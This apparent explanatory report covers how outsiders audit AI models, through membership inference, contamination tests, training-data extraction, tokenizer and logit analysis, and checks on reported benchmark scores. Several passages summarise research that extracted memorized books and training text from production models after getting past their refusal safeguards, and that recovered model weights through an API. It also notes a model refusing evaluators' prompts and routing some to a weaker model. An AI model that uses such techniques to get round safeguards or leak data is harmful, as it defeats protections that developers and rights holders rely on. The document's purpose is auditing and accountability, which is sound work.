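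A low score does not prove wrongdoing. *Silent Updates* (2026), which scores companies on whether they disclose changes to models already in use, warns that the absence of public evidence is not evidence of misconduct. A company that scores zero may still have done the work, for example by measuring the overlap between its tests and its training data without publishing the result.

The completeness of a disclosure is just as hard to judge. A company can accurately list its five largest data sources and still omit a smaller source that would expose it to a lawsuit.

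Finally, an answer can earn a point even if it is of little use. One indicator covers how a company pays for the data it licenses. IBM earned the point by saying that it paid three suppliers "with a license fee" and that its contract with a fourth prevented it from saying more. It also earned the point for explaining how outside researchers can get free access to its model, although it offers no such scheme to the general public. Another point was for describing the training data in enough detail to replicate. IBM earned it, but that does not mean that anyone could rebuild the dataset, because the indicator requires nothing for data that a company developed internally, and IBM has not released some of its own.

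## What a released model reveals about its training and size

The Foundation Model Transparency Index and similar surveys mostly score what companies say. Outsiders can also study a released model directly, because its behaviour contains traces of its training data and size that the developer never chose to publish. These traces vary widely in how much they prove, and for most of them a positive result is much stronger evidence than a negative one.

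### Testing for a single text

Membership inference is a statistical test of whether a given text was in a model's training data. The simplest version uses the model's loss, which measures how badly the model predicts the text. A language model reads a text as a series of tokens and gives a probability to every possible next token. Its loss on a text x of n tokens is

L(x) = −(1/n) Σ log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁)

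where p is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. If the model gave every token a probability of 1/2, the loss would be about 0.69. At 1/8 it would be about 2.08. Training pushes the loss down on the training texts, so the tester picks a threshold and flags any text with a loss below it.

A model's loss on a text depends mostly on how predictable the text is. A standard software licence has a low loss in almost any model, and an odd poem may have a high loss even in a model that trained on it. Researchers have tried to correct for this by subtracting a second model's loss on the same text, dividing by the text's compressed size, or looking only at the least probable tokens.

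*Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?* (Duan, Suri and colleagues, 2024) tested the loss threshold and four refinements on the Pythia models, whose training data is public. Each test was scored by its AUC, the probability that it ranks a random training text above a random text from outside the training data. Random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect test scores 1. On the largest model, which has 12 billion weights, the loss threshold scored 0.513 and the best refinement 0.558 for texts drawn from the whole dataset. No test exceeded 0.6 on any kind of text except computer code.

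Duan and colleagues gave two main reasons why it is hard to tell whether a text was in a model's training data. First, developers usually show a model each text only about once, among a huge number of others, so a single text leaves little trace. Second, texts outside the training data share wording with texts in it. In Wikipedia articles that were not in the training data, about a third of seven-word sequences still appeared somewhere in it.

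Some earlier tests had seemed to work much better, largely because of how researchers chose the texts. One popular benchmark used Wikipedia articles from before 2017 as training texts and articles from after the start of 2023 as outside texts. *CheckMIABench* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that another team trained a simple classifier on the articles' words, without using the language model. It correctly identified 94.7% of the older articles while wrongly flagging 5% of the newer ones, and easily beat the best membership test. The classifier and the membership test were probably both detecting differences in dates and topics.

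For a cleaner comparison, Wang and colleagues took models saved partway through training and compared the texts already used to train each one with those scheduled to come next. Because the developers had shuffled the texts, the two groups should not have differed in any other way. On Pythia models with up to 2.8 billion weights, none of six published tests had an AUC significantly above chance.

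More expensive tests can beat chance at detecting whether a model was trained on a particular text. In *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, Hayes and Shumailov (2025) trained many reference models to learn how a model behaves with and without that text in its training data. Their attack's AUC stayed below 0.7 in practical settings, and few outsiders could afford to run it against a leading company's model.

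The most informative experiment so far uses OLMo 2 1B, a small model from the Allen Institute for AI, which publishes its data and training recipe. In *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence*, Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues (2026) repeated the last 50 billion tokens of the model's pretraining with about 0.2% of the data replaced. They had matched documents in pairs by source, length and difficulty, and chose one from each pair at random to include in the training data. The institute's own version of the model, which was not trained on the inserted documents, served as the reference.

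Training on a document once made each of its tokens about 2% more probable on average. In 85% of pairs, the inserted document's probability rose more than its partner's. The effect is therefore real, but it varies too much between documents to reliably show whether a particular one was inserted. Even with a nearly perfect reference, which no real outsider would have, the main test detected only 3.8% of the inserted documents at a 1% false-positive rate. Without any reference, the best AUC was 0.566.

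With a separate threshold for each source, the test identified 52% of posts from the question-and-answer site StackExchange but only 5.5% of full-length scientific papers. It did better with repetition, identifying 79% of papers that the model had been trained on eight times, though that figure rests on only about 100 pairs. The later stages of training, which turn the text predictor into an assistant, left 89% of the average effect in place, so most of the evidence remains in the finished product.

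### What a positive result is worth

Suppose a test catches 5% of training texts and wrongly flags 1% of the others, which is slightly better than Banaei and colleagues achieved with their main test. A tester's confidence in a positive result should depend on what share of the candidates were training texts.

Suppose a test for whether a text was in a model's training data flags 5% of training texts and 1% of other texts. If half of 10,000 candidate texts were in the training data, the test flags 250 of the 5,000 training texts and 50 of the 5,000 others, so 250 of 300 flags, or 83%, are correct. If only one candidate in a hundred was in the training data, the same test flags 5 of the 100 training texts and 99 of the 9,900 others, so only 5 of 104 flags, or about 5%, are correct.

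Banaei and colleagues calculated how often a flag from their own test would be right. It was right 79% of the time when half the candidates were training texts, 17% of the time when 5% were, and 0.8% of the time when 0.2% were. Before any test, the odds that a text was used in training may be high for a bestselling novel that has circulated for years in pirated collections and low for an obscure blog, but nobody outside the company knows them exactly.

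A tester learns almost nothing from a negative result. In the example where half the candidates were in the training data, a text that the test doesn't flag still has a 49% chance of having been among them.

### Can anyone know the error rate?

The example assumed a 1% false-positive rate, which is the chance that the test would have flagged the text if the developer had left it out of the training data. Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024), in *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained*, argue that nobody can establish such a rate for a commercial model. Measuring it directly would mean retraining the model many times without the text, which requires the company's data, its training recipe and a lot of money.

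The obvious substitute is to run the test on similar texts that were certainly not in the training data, but these are hard to find. Articles written after the model's training cut-off mention new events, which alone may make them harder for the model to predict. Articles from just before and just after the cut-off are more alike, but the stated cut-off may be wrong, and the company may have last collected that source a year earlier. An author could compare a published book with its unpublished drafts, but the two usually differ in quality.

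Zhang and colleagues give a neater reason why drafts fail. Suppose J. K. Rowling had chosen her hero's name at random and could just as easily have picked Leo Osborne. A model never trained on her books would still assign a higher probability to "Harry Potter" than to "Leo Osborne", because it had been trained on reviews, fan sites and Wikipedia. Other websites repeat a book's details after it is published, so a higher probability for those details doesn't prove that the company trained the model on the book.

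In the OLMo experiment, scientific papers that Banaei and colleagues had held out of training still became about 4% more probable per token, apparently because the model had trained on similar papers. The papers it had trained on gained only about 2% beyond that. A tester who had no matched papers and compared the model with an older one could easily mistake the larger effect of training on similar papers for the effect of training on the papers themselves.

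Dataset inference combines weak signals from many texts and tests whether they are stronger overall than the signals from a comparable collection outside the training data. Puerto, Gubri and colleagues (2024) argued in *Scaling Up Membership Inference* that membership inference works on language models only when the tester presents multiple documents. Banaei and colleagues found that, with their nearly perfect reference, 13 matched pairs gave an 80% chance of detecting the training at the usual 5% significance level. With an earlier public version of the model as the reference, it took 87 pairs.

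A newspaper with thousands of articles can easily supply thirteen. But it still needs comparable articles that it knows the company didn't use, and a larger collection doesn't correct a biased comparison. Pooling therefore addresses the complaint that the signal is weak, but not Zhang and colleagues' objection about the error rate.

One way to show that a model was trained on a web page is to plant evidence in advance. A publisher draws a random string of characters, called a canary, from a large set of possible strings and hides it in the page. The publisher later ranks all the possible strings by the model's loss, from lowest to highest. If the model never saw the canary, its rank is random, and the chance that it falls in the top k of N strings is at most k/N. With 1,000 possible strings, treating a top-ten rank as evidence of training gives a false-positive rate of at most 1%. This calculation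 requires no knowledge of the training data. Publishers can do something similar with watermarks, which are slight, randomly chosen preferences for some words over others.

The mathematics behind canaries is sound, but they are useless for text published before its owner began planting them. A company can also remove strings that look like gibberish, in which case a negative result shows only that the canary is missing from the training data, which may still include the article around it.

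Developers could make outside audits of training data much easier by setting aside a random sample of their data before training and releasing it later. Outsiders would then have the comparison texts they lack. Wang and colleagues make a similar request, asking developers to remove duplicates from the whole dataset at once before splitting off the part they will not train on. Releasing the sample would reveal something about a company's sources, but far less than publishing the full dataset.

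### Testing for a leaked benchmark

Benchmark contamination is in one respect easier to detect than a single article in the training data, because a benchmark has hundreds or thousands of questions in a published order. *Proving Test Set Contamination in Black Box Language Models* (Oren, Meister and colleagues, 2023) uses that order to test for contamination.

If the order of the questions is arbitrary, a model that has never seen the benchmark has no reason to prefer the published order to any other. A model that trained on the file may have memorized which question follows which. The tester therefore joins the questions into one long text, asks for the probability of that text, and repeats this for many shuffled versions. With m shuffles, the p-value is

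p = (number of shuffles more probable than the published order + 1) / (m + 1)

The p-value is the chance that a model with no knowledge of the benchmark would favour the published order at least as strongly as the tested model does. If the tested model favours none of 99 shuffles over the published order, p is 1/100. Oren and colleagues also developed a faster version of the test, which splits the benchmark into blocks and compares each block's published order with the average of its shuffles.

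They tried this on a model they had trained, with ten test sets mixed into its data. The faster version detected all seven test sets that appeared ten or more times, with p-values of at most two in a hundred billion. It missed all three that appeared once. In another experiment, it began to detect test sets reliably at about four copies.

A positive result is strong evidence of contamination if the questions have no natural order. Oren and colleagues could guarantee this for their own test sets by shuffling them first, but not for benchmarks published by others. Fourteen of the subject files in MMLU, a well-known exam benchmark, gave positive results on models that couldn't have seen them. *MEGAVERSE* (2023) applied the test to several open models and multilingual benchmarks, and reported contamination in all but one of the models. This result also calls for caution, because one of the benchmarks,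 XQuAD, asks several questions about each passage. If the file keeps those questions together, a model might well prefer the published order without having seen it.

Oren and colleagues found little evidence that the four popular models they audited had been trained on the benchmarks. The clearest signal was a p-value of 0.001 for Mistral 7B on a set of school science questions, but with about thirty comparisons, there is a 3% chance of at least one such result by luck. A negative result means only that the model probably wasn't trained on many copies of the benchmark in its published order, so a developer that shuffled or paraphrased the questions would still pass.

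More recent studies have often used a cruder test, giving the model the first part of a question and checking whether it reproduces the rest. One team reported that Alibaba's Qwen2.5-Math-7B, given the first 60% of each problem in a set called MATH-500, completed 54.6% of the problems word for word. This cast doubt on a series of papers that had used Qwen models and MATH-500 to demonstrate new training methods.

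In *How Much Is Left Matters*, Anand (2026) checked how often this test is wrong, using as a control 60 problems from the 2025 and 2026 editions of AIME, an American mathematics competition. The 2026 problems are newer than all seven models in the study. When the models saw 80% of a problem, they reproduced the rest exactly in 8.6% of cases, or 6.2% for the 2026 problems alone. This happened because AIME problems often end with a phrase like "Find m+n", which was sometimes all that was left to complete. When the models saw 60% or less, there were no exact matches, so the finding about Qwen still holds.

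Anand also found that the test can miss contamination. DeepSeek made two of the models by further training Qwen2.5-Math models, including the one that had completed over half of MATH-500. DeepSeek's versions showed almost no sign of having memorized the problems. They may have lost the ability to recite the problems but kept the benefit of having seen them, though Anand doesn't claim to have proved this.

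*The Reliability Gap in Benchmark Auditing* (Zarzecki, Dubiński and Cygert, 2026) tested three other methods on 25 models and got the right answer in only 201 of 335 trials. Dataset inference, the best of the three, was right in 28 of 32 trials that used about as much text as a typical benchmark has, provided it had comparable unseen text. It raised false alarms when the comparison text differed. A variant that uses another model to generate the comparison text was right in 12 of the 32. The third method, which checks whether showing the model other examples from a benchmark makes its predictions worse, flagged every dataset in those trials, including the half that the models had never seen.

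These results make a finding of "no contamination" hard to interpret. Shihab, Akter and Sharma (2026), in *When Is Benchmark Contamination Detectable?*, offer a rough guide to what an audit could have found. Let e be the gap between a test's average scores for seen and unseen questions, in standard deviations, and m the number of questions. For an 80% chance of detection at the 5% level, the smallest share of leaked questions that the audit can detect is about

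α = 2.49 / (e√m)

With 1,000 questions and a gap of half a standard deviation, α, the share of the benchmark that must have leaked for the audit to detect it, is about 16%. If a company had trained on 50 of the questions, the audit would probably have missed it. With a gap of 0.1 standard deviations, α rises to 79%. Shihab and colleagues found that this formula is unreliable when the number of questions it gives is small, and they recommend simulating the actual test instead. An auditor who reports no contamination should also report how much the audit could have missed.

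A developer can measure verbatim overlap by searching its own files, which is more reliable than any of these tests. But no company in the 2025 Transparency Index earned the point for reporting that overlap.

### Recovering memorized text

Extraction avoids much of the statistical analysis. If a model produces a long passage of a book that the user didn't supply, the passage must have been in its training data. Researchers usually give an open model 50 tokens of a known training text and check whether it produces the next 50 exactly.

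Outsiders don't have the training data for commercial models, so in *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models* (2023), Nasr and colleagues compared ChatGPT's output with a large collection of text from the internet. They counted only exact matches of at least 50 tokens, or roughly 38 words. For about $200, they recovered more than 10,000 distinct passages, even though OpenAI had trained ChatGPT not to recite its data and ordinary conversations gave little sign that it could.

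Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting books from production language models*, went after whole books. In August and September 2025, they tested four commercial models, all since superseded, on thirteen books. They counted only near-exact passages of at least 100 words that appeared in the same order as in the book. The results for the first Harry Potter novel were as follows:

| Model | Share of the book recovered | Longest passage, in words |
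|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 95.8% | 6,658 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.8% | 9,070 |
| Grok 3 | 70.3% | 6,337 |
| GPT-4.1 | 4.0% | 821 |

Claude 3.7 Sonnet also produced more than 94% of three other books, including George Orwell's *1984*. Most attempts recovered far less, usually no more than 10% of the book. As a control, Ahmed and colleagues tried a novel published in July 2025, after the cut-off dates of all four models, and none of the models could continue even its opening.

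The table is not a ranking of the companies, because each figure comes from the most successful run, the settings differed between models, and the researchers had to overcome the safeguards of Claude and GPT-4.1 but not of the other two. GPT-4.1's figure is 4% because it refused to continue after the first chapter, so it is weak evidence of how much the model had memorized.

The argument for treating such passages as proof is that a model would be very unlikely to produce them without having trained on the book. Even if a model that had never seen a book could guess each next word correctly half the time, it would get 100 words in a row right about once in 10³⁰ attempts. Zhang and colleagues accept extraction as evidence for much the same reason, though they reject ordinary membership inference.

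A passage has to be long and unpredictable for a model's reproduction of it to be good evidence that the model was trained on it. *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On* (2025) gives examples of text that models completed although the exact sequence was missing from their training data, including a calendar, the alphabet and a list of American presidents with their terms of office. *Train Once, Answer All* (2025) looked for memorized 50-token sequences in OLMo 2's training data and found that many were software licences and other boilerplate. If a copyright owner shows only that a model can reproduce a sentence or two of stock phrases, that is very little evidence that it was trained on their work.

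Extraction also doesn't show where the company got the text. A recovered chapter might come from a pirated copy, a licensed one, or quotations scattered over the web. Recovering nearly all of a novel makes scattered quotations a much less plausible source, but it doesn't show whether the copy was pirated or licensed. *Extractable Memorization From First Principles* (2026) warns that people who cite extraction research in lawsuits don't always check whether their evidence supports their claims.

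Failure to extract a text from a model does not show that the text was absent from the training data. Models memorize only a small part of their training data, mainly text that appears many times. A company can also block the output without changing what the model has stored. In the two American judgments on training that Ahmed and colleagues discuss, both judges noted that the authors who were suing had not shown substantial extraction, but this does not establish that their books were never used.

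### What the tokenizer gives away

A tokenizer is a program that cuts text into tokens before a model reads it. Many developers publish theirs because programmers need it to run an open model or to count the tokens they will pay for. Hayase and colleagues showed in *Data Mixture Inference* (2024) that a tokenizer also contains a record of the data the developer used to build it.

Tokenizers are usually built with byte-pair encoding, which starts with single characters or the bytes that encode them. The algorithm finds the most common adjacent pair in a sample of text, merges it into one token, and repeats this tens of thousands of times. The published tokenizer lists these merges in order, so each merge shows that its pair was more common than any other at that point. How common a pair is depends on the mixture of languages and code in the sample.

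A toy example shows how this narrows down the mixture. Suppose the sample contains only English and German, with a share a of English, and that certain pairs occur this often in every 1,000 letters (the counts are invented):

| Pair | English | German | Mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| th | 30 | 2 | 2 + 28a |
| en | 10 | 40 | 40 − 30a |
| in | 20 | 15 | 15 + 5a |

If the first merge is "th", it must have been at least as common as "en", so 2 + 28a ≥ 40 − 30a, and a, the English share, is at least 0.66. If the second merge is "en", it must have been at least as common as "in", so 40 − 30a ≥ 15 + 5a, and a is at most 0.71. Together, the two merges show that the English share is between 66% and 71%.

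Hayase and colleagues did this with thousands of merges and many kinds of text. They used linear programming, a standard method for finding the values that best satisfy a set of inequalities. They had to allow some inequalities to be violated, because an outsider's samples of German or Python will never quite match the developer's. Their estimates were very close on tokenizers they had built from known mixtures. For commercial tokenizers, they estimated that about 39% of the data behind GPT-4o's tokenizer was not in English, and that code made up about 60% of the data behind the tokenizers of GPT-3.5 and an early Claude.

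These are estimates for the tokenizer's data, which may be quite different from the model's. Developers usually build the tokenizer first, from a much smaller sample. They may include extra Hindi or Thai so that the model handles those languages more efficiently, or they may reuse an old tokenizer. Hayase and colleagues found that Meta built Llama 3's tokenizer by extending GPT-3.5's, so part of it reflects choices OpenAI made for another model.

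The text used to build a tokenizer can differ from the text used to train the model. The tokenizer of GPT-2 and GPT-3 had a single token for "SolidGoldMagikarp", a Reddit username, so the name must have been common in the text used to build the tokenizer. But when the researchers Jessica Rumbelow and Matthew Watkins asked GPT-3 models to repeat it in 2023, the models evaded the request or produced a different word, most likely because they had hardly ever seen the name in training.

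The method also finds only the categories the tester supplies. It can distinguish English from Python but not a licensed novel from a pirated one. Even so, an approximate language mix is more than most companies disclose about their training data.

### Measuring a model's width from its scores

The last trace comes from simple algebra. At each step, a language model condenses everything it has read so far into a list of d numbers, called the hidden vector h. The length of this list, d, is the model's hidden width. The model then multiplies h by a fixed matrix W to get a score for every token in its vocabulary:

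z = Wh

The vocabulary may contain 100,000 tokens, so z is a list of 100,000 scores. But all of them come from the d numbers in h, and d is typically only a few thousand.

Suppose the vocabulary has three tokens, the hidden width is 2, and the rows of W are (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1). Then the scores are z = (h₁, h₂, h₁ + h₂), so the third score is always the sum of the other two. If the model gives the first two tokens scores of 2 and 5, the third must get 7. Every list of scores therefore lies on the same plane in three-dimensional space. An outsider who doesn't know W can collect enough of these lists, notice that they fill only two dimensions, and conclude that the hidden width is 2.

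The same method works at full scale. If a model has a hidden width of 4,096, an outsider who collects 5,000 score lists will find that only 4,096 are independent and the rest are combinations of those. Rounding errors obscure this count, so the outsider computes how much the lists vary in each direction and looks for the point where the variation suddenly drops to almost nothing. If the interface returns log-probabilities instead of raw scores, the count can be off by one, which is easy to correct.

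Commercial interfaces returned log-probabilities for only a handful of tokens at a time, but until early 2024 some also let users raise or lower the scores of chosen tokens. Researchers could combine the two features to reconstruct the log-probabilities of every token. In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024), Carlini and colleagues found that two older OpenAI models, ada and babbage, had hidden widths of 1,024 and 2,048. They recovered the whole output matrix W for both, up to a change of coordinates, for less than $20. They also found the width of GPT-3.5 Turbo but agreed not to publish it. Finlayson and colleagues independently estimated it at about 4,096 in *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information* (2024).

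A clear result is close to proof of the width, because it follows from how these models compute their scores. It is much weaker evidence of total size. A standard model with L layers has roughly 12Ld² weights, excluding those that handle the vocabulary. With d = 4,096, that gives 6.4 billion weights for 32 layers and 16 billion for 80. A model that uses only some of its weights for each token could have many more. The width also can't be used to infer how long the company trained the model or on what data. If no sudden drop appears, the provider may have added noise or another step after the multiplication, so a failed measurement doesn't show that the model is unusually wide.

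Anyone can read the width of an open-weights model from its published files, so the technique matters only for closed models. After Carlini and colleagues warned the companies, OpenAI and Google changed their interfaces to prevent the attack or make it much more expensive. They had good reason to, since W is part of the product and a competitor could have copied it. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) explains that companies resist giving auditors more access partly because even ordinary interface access can let people reverse engineer a model's characteristics and extract its training data.

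But the change also removed an auditing tool. Finlayson and colleagues had suggested that customers could use the same property of the scores to detect when a provider had swapped models without telling them. The loss threshold and the ordering test also need token probabilities, so restricting these makes it harder to check training data for copyrighted books and leaked benchmarks. A provider worried about competitors could withhold the scores from the public but give them to auditors under a confidentiality agreement.

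## Checking the evaluation results that developers report

Test scores are the evidence about a model that most readers see. In principle, anyone can check them by giving the model the same test, but the score can also depend on the harness, or scaffold, which is the software that gives a model its tools and instructions. Epoch AI, a research institute that runs many benchmarks, reported that changing the harness can move GPT-5's score on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming problems, by up to 11 points, and Kimi K2 Thinking's by up to 15.

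### A checklist for reading a score

A reader needs seven details to interpret a score. The table below compares them with what OpenAI published when it launched GPT-6 Astra in September 2026.

| Detail | Why it matters | What OpenAI gave |
|---|---|---|
| Exact model version | Customers may get a different one | Partly: it named the models, but warned that ChatGPT may behave slightly differently |
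| Effort setting | More reasoning usually raises the score | Partly: every score is the maximum at any effort, but the table omits the level |
| Tools and harness | They can matter more than the choice of model | For some tests |
| Number of attempts | More tries mean more successes | Rarely: for SRE-Bench, 88.0% in one attempt and 99.2% within four |
| Questions left out | The missing ones may be the hardest | For OSWorld 2.0, where it used only tasks that work offline |
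| Safeguards on or off | A refusal counts as a failure | Off for the main hacking tests |
| Uncertainty | Small gaps may be luck | No margins of error in the table |

This is fairly good for a launch announcement. OpenAI also included tests on which Astra scored lower than a competitor. For example, Astra scored 57.2% on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions, while Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 scored 65.0%.

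The most serious gap in reported results is the lack of error margins. ISED's *What information should AI evaluators share?*, guidance from the Canadian government, gives the example of a model that answers 83 of 100 questions correctly. The 95% confidence interval runs from 74% to 89%, so a rival that answers 87 may be no better. OpenAI's 97.6% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath suggests more precision than that tier's 41 private problems can support. Astra solved 40 of them and Claude Fable 5.1 solved 36.

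Outsiders also can't rerun tests they don't have access to. OpenAI calls GPT-6 Astra its most aligned model, and four of the six alignment results in its table come from internal benchmarks. It helps to know whether a developer wrote such a test before or after training the model, since the model may have been trained on similar material. OpenAI clarified the timing six days after publishing the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), according to the card's change log.

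Companies also follow different conventions for reporting scores. According to Digital Applied (2026), Anthropic mostly reported Claude Fable 5's scores as averages of five trials at maximum effort, and copied its rivals' figures from their own documents. A reader who compares the two companies' tables may therefore be comparing an average with a maximum. Maximum effort also isn't always best. Two days after publishing its *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5, Anthropic corrected the setting at which the model had done best on one benchmark from "max" to "high".

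### Reporting the best of several tries

Suppose a developer trains N equally good variants of a model, tests each once and publishes only the highest score. Each score is the variant's true ability plus some luck, and the developer has picked the luckiest. If the luck follows a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, the published score is too high on average by σ times

∫ x · N · φ(x) · Φ(x)^(N−1) dx

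where φ is the standard normal density and Φ(x) is the chance that a single draw falls below x. The integral is the expected maximum of N draws. The last column below applies it to a test of 500 questions that every variant answers correctly 80% of the time, so that σ is √(0.8 × 0.2 / 500), or about 1.8 percentage points.

| Variants tested | Expected maximum, in standard deviations | Inflation on the 500-question test, in points |
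|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.56 | 1.0 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 2.8 |
| 27 | 2.0 | 3.6 |
| 50 | 2.25 | 4.0 |

The table assumes that the variants' luck is independent, which is unrealistic if they all take the same test. Variants of one model tend to fail on the same questions, and an easy set of questions raises all their scores equally, so it doesn't help the developer pick a lucky one. If every pair of scores has correlation ρ, the inflation shrinks by a factor of √(1 − ρ). Yang and Chen (2026), in *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?*, measured this correlation in a family of five closely related models. It was 0.46 when they treated individual questions as the source of luck and 0.92 when they treated whole subjects as the source. With 27 variants, the inflation would be about 1.5 and 0.6 standard deviations, respectively.

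Outsiders do not know how many hidden variants there are or how similar they are. Yang and Chen therefore calculate, for each assumed level of correlation, how many there could be with a published lead still statistically convincing. For example, a lead might remain convincing with 17 variants whose scores correlate at 0.56 or more, but not with 27. Yang and Chen also checked 394 claims that one model on the Open LLM Leaderboard beat the model ranked just below it. In 391 cases, the lead was too small to be statistically convincing even if the developer had tested only one variant.

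A public contest inflates the winner's score too, even if nobody hides anything. In *SOTA or Luck?*, Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026) studied 173 entries on SWE-bench Verified, where two models shared the lead at 79.2%. They repeatedly drew random samples of the tasks, ranked the models on each sample, and measured how far the winner's score on the sample exceeded its score on the full set. After rescaling for the smaller samples, they estimated that the leaders' scores were 0.9 points too high. Seven of the 13 increases in the benchmark's record score in 2025 were smaller than that. Xu and colleagues put 13 models in the top tier and could not reliably rank them within it.

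If the variants differ in quality, picking the highest scorer also tends to pick a better model, so part of the gain in score is real. The developer can remove the part due to luck by testing the chosen variant again on fresh questions and reporting the second score.

### "The Leaderboard Illusion"

The best-known dispute over hidden variants concerns Chatbot Arena, a website where people enter a prompt, compare answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. A statistical method called the Bradley–Terry model turns the votes into scores. On the usual scale, a model that leads another by 100 points should win about 64% of the contests between them, and one that leads by 11 points should win about 52%.

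Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, examined data on two million of these contests, covering 243 models from 42 providers between January 2024 and April 2025. They also collected about 5,800 contests from the live site to look for unreleased models under code names. They attributed 27 such models to Meta in the run-up to Llama 4's release, or 43 including the separate image leaderboard. Google had 10 and Amazon 7, as The Decoder reported, and academic laboratories had none. Providers could publish the best variant's score and withdraw the others.

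Singh and colleagues' estimates of the advantage vary widely. In one place they report that testing ten variants raised the best score by about 100 points in a simulation, and in another that testing twenty raised it by about 50. They also tested the effect on the real site. They entered the same model twice under different names, and the two entries scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models in between. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine in between.

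The paper discloses that eight of its thirteen authors work at Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard. LMArena, which operates the site, replied in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that its policy on testing unreleased models had been public since March 2024 and that any provider could use it. It objected that the 100-point figure depended on a spread the authors had chosen arbitrarily, and estimated the real effect at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, shrinking as new votes came in. LMArena also noted that the confidence intervals of the two identical entries overlapped.

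LMArena is right about the simulation. But its point about overlapping intervals doesn't support its case, because a provider that enters many identical models exploits the random variation between their scores. The intervals in the experiment were about ±21 points. If they are 95% intervals, the standard deviation is about 11 points, and the best of 27 identical models would score roughly 20 points too high. That is more than LMArena's estimate, which probably assumes more votes per model, but far less than 100.

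A provider can gain much more by entering a model made for the contest. In a statement from April 2025, reproduced by Willison (2025), LMArena said that Meta's Llama 4 entry was "a customized model to optimize for human preference" and that Meta should have made this clearer. The Decoder reported that the ordinary version did significantly worse. The missing detail was the exact model version, the first item on the checklist.

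Testing many variants also gives developers data to train on. Singh and colleagues estimated that Google and OpenAI had each received about a fifth of all Arena prompts. When they raised the share of Arena data in a model's training mixture from zero to 70%, its win rate on a related benchmark, ArenaHard, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. LMArena replied that ArenaHard has only 500 questions and an AI judge, so the result is weak evidence about human votes. That is a fair objection to the size of the gain, but it would be surprising if training on real users' prompts didn't improve Arena scores at all.

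Singh and colleagues wanted the site to publish every variant's score permanently and cap the number of private variants, perhaps at three per provider. The rules in Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation* don't go that far. Providers may still test several variants and get the results privately, and a released model's score counts as preliminary until enough new votes arrive. This corrects for a lucky score in private testing, provided the final score gives the new votes enough weight, but readers still don't learn how many variants a company tried.

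### When outsiders run the test again

Outsiders who repeat a developer's test often get much the same result. Epoch AI compared its own scores with the published ones for eight models, each from a different developer, on GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 difficult science questions. The published score for GPT-5 was 85.7% and Epoch's was 84.5%. For Meta's Llama 4 Maverick, the scores were 69.8% and 67%. None of the eight differences was statistically significant, and Epoch's score was higher in two cases.

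This is good evidence against gross exaggeration on a simple, widely used test. It can't rule out slight exaggeration, because Epoch AI's margins of error were wide enough that it could have missed a gap of about four points for any of the models. An earlier comparison found a large difference. Anthropic reported 65% on the same test for the version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet that it released in October 2024, while Epoch got an average of 55% over 16 runs, plus or minus three points. Epoch suspected that different settings caused the gap but couldn't identify them, since testers often don't report their prompts.

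Astra's recent scores on ARC-AGI-3, a test built from puzzle-like games, differed widely between two harnesses. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, published by ARC Prize, which owns the benchmark, gives both results. Astra scored 62.7% at a cost of $26,000 with the standard harness, which lets a model carry forward the notes it selects. It scored 99.9% at a cost of $19,000 with a second harness, which preserves the model's reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations.

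OpenAI disclosed the harness in a footnote and said that it better matched real-world use. OpenAI had already found that the same two features raised the score of an older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, from 13.3% to 38.3% on the public games. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* is therefore only partly right, because Sol's score with those features was still far below Astra's 99.9%. But OpenAI's launch table puts Astra's 99.9% next to a score below 20% for Sol, and the footnote mentions the special harness only for Astra, so some of the apparent progress between the two models is probably due to the harness.

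Epoch recommends using a standard harness to compare models and the best available product to find out what a model can do. A buyer may want the score from the standard harness, while someone worried about dangerous capabilities should want the score from the best product.

Safeguards can prevent a re-test altogether. *Claude’s Benchmark Problems* reports that several independent organizations could not fully evaluate Claude Fable 5, the public version of Claude Mythos 5. Fable 5 refused some of their prompts, and the system passed others to a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8. On one benchmark, ProgramBench, the substitution rate was 100%. An outsider's lower score may therefore be a poor measure of the underlying model even if it accurately measures the product.

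Independent testers also make mistakes. When Epoch ran open models through different hosting companies, some hosts returned empty or truncated answers, and the problem was worse for newer models. Developers have technical trouble too. OpenAI tested its o3 and o4-mini models on only 477 of the 500 SWE-bench Verified problems because of difficulties with the testing infrastructure.

### FrontierMath

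Epoch AI announced the FrontierMath benchmark in November 2024 and kept the problems unpublished. The announcement didn't mention that OpenAI had paid for the benchmark. Epoch later explained in *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* that OpenAI had commissioned 300 problems, owned them, and had access to the questions and solutions, except for the solutions to 50 problems that Epoch was setting aside. Epoch had needed OpenAI's permission to name it publicly, and received that permission shortly before OpenAI announced its new model, o3, that December. Many of the mathematicians who wrote the problems had not known about the arrangement, although the contract allowed Epoch to tell them that the sponsor was an AI company.

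OpenAI said in December 2024 that o3 could solve more than 25% of FrontierMath problems, when no other model had managed more than 2%. Epoch AI tested o3 after its public release in April 2025 and got about 10%. Epoch's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* lists possible reasons for the gap: OpenAI may have used a better harness or more computing power, and it may have tested on an earlier set of 180 problems, while Epoch used 290. BusinessGhana noted that OpenAI's December results had also included a lower figure that matched Epoch's, but most people remembered only the higher one.

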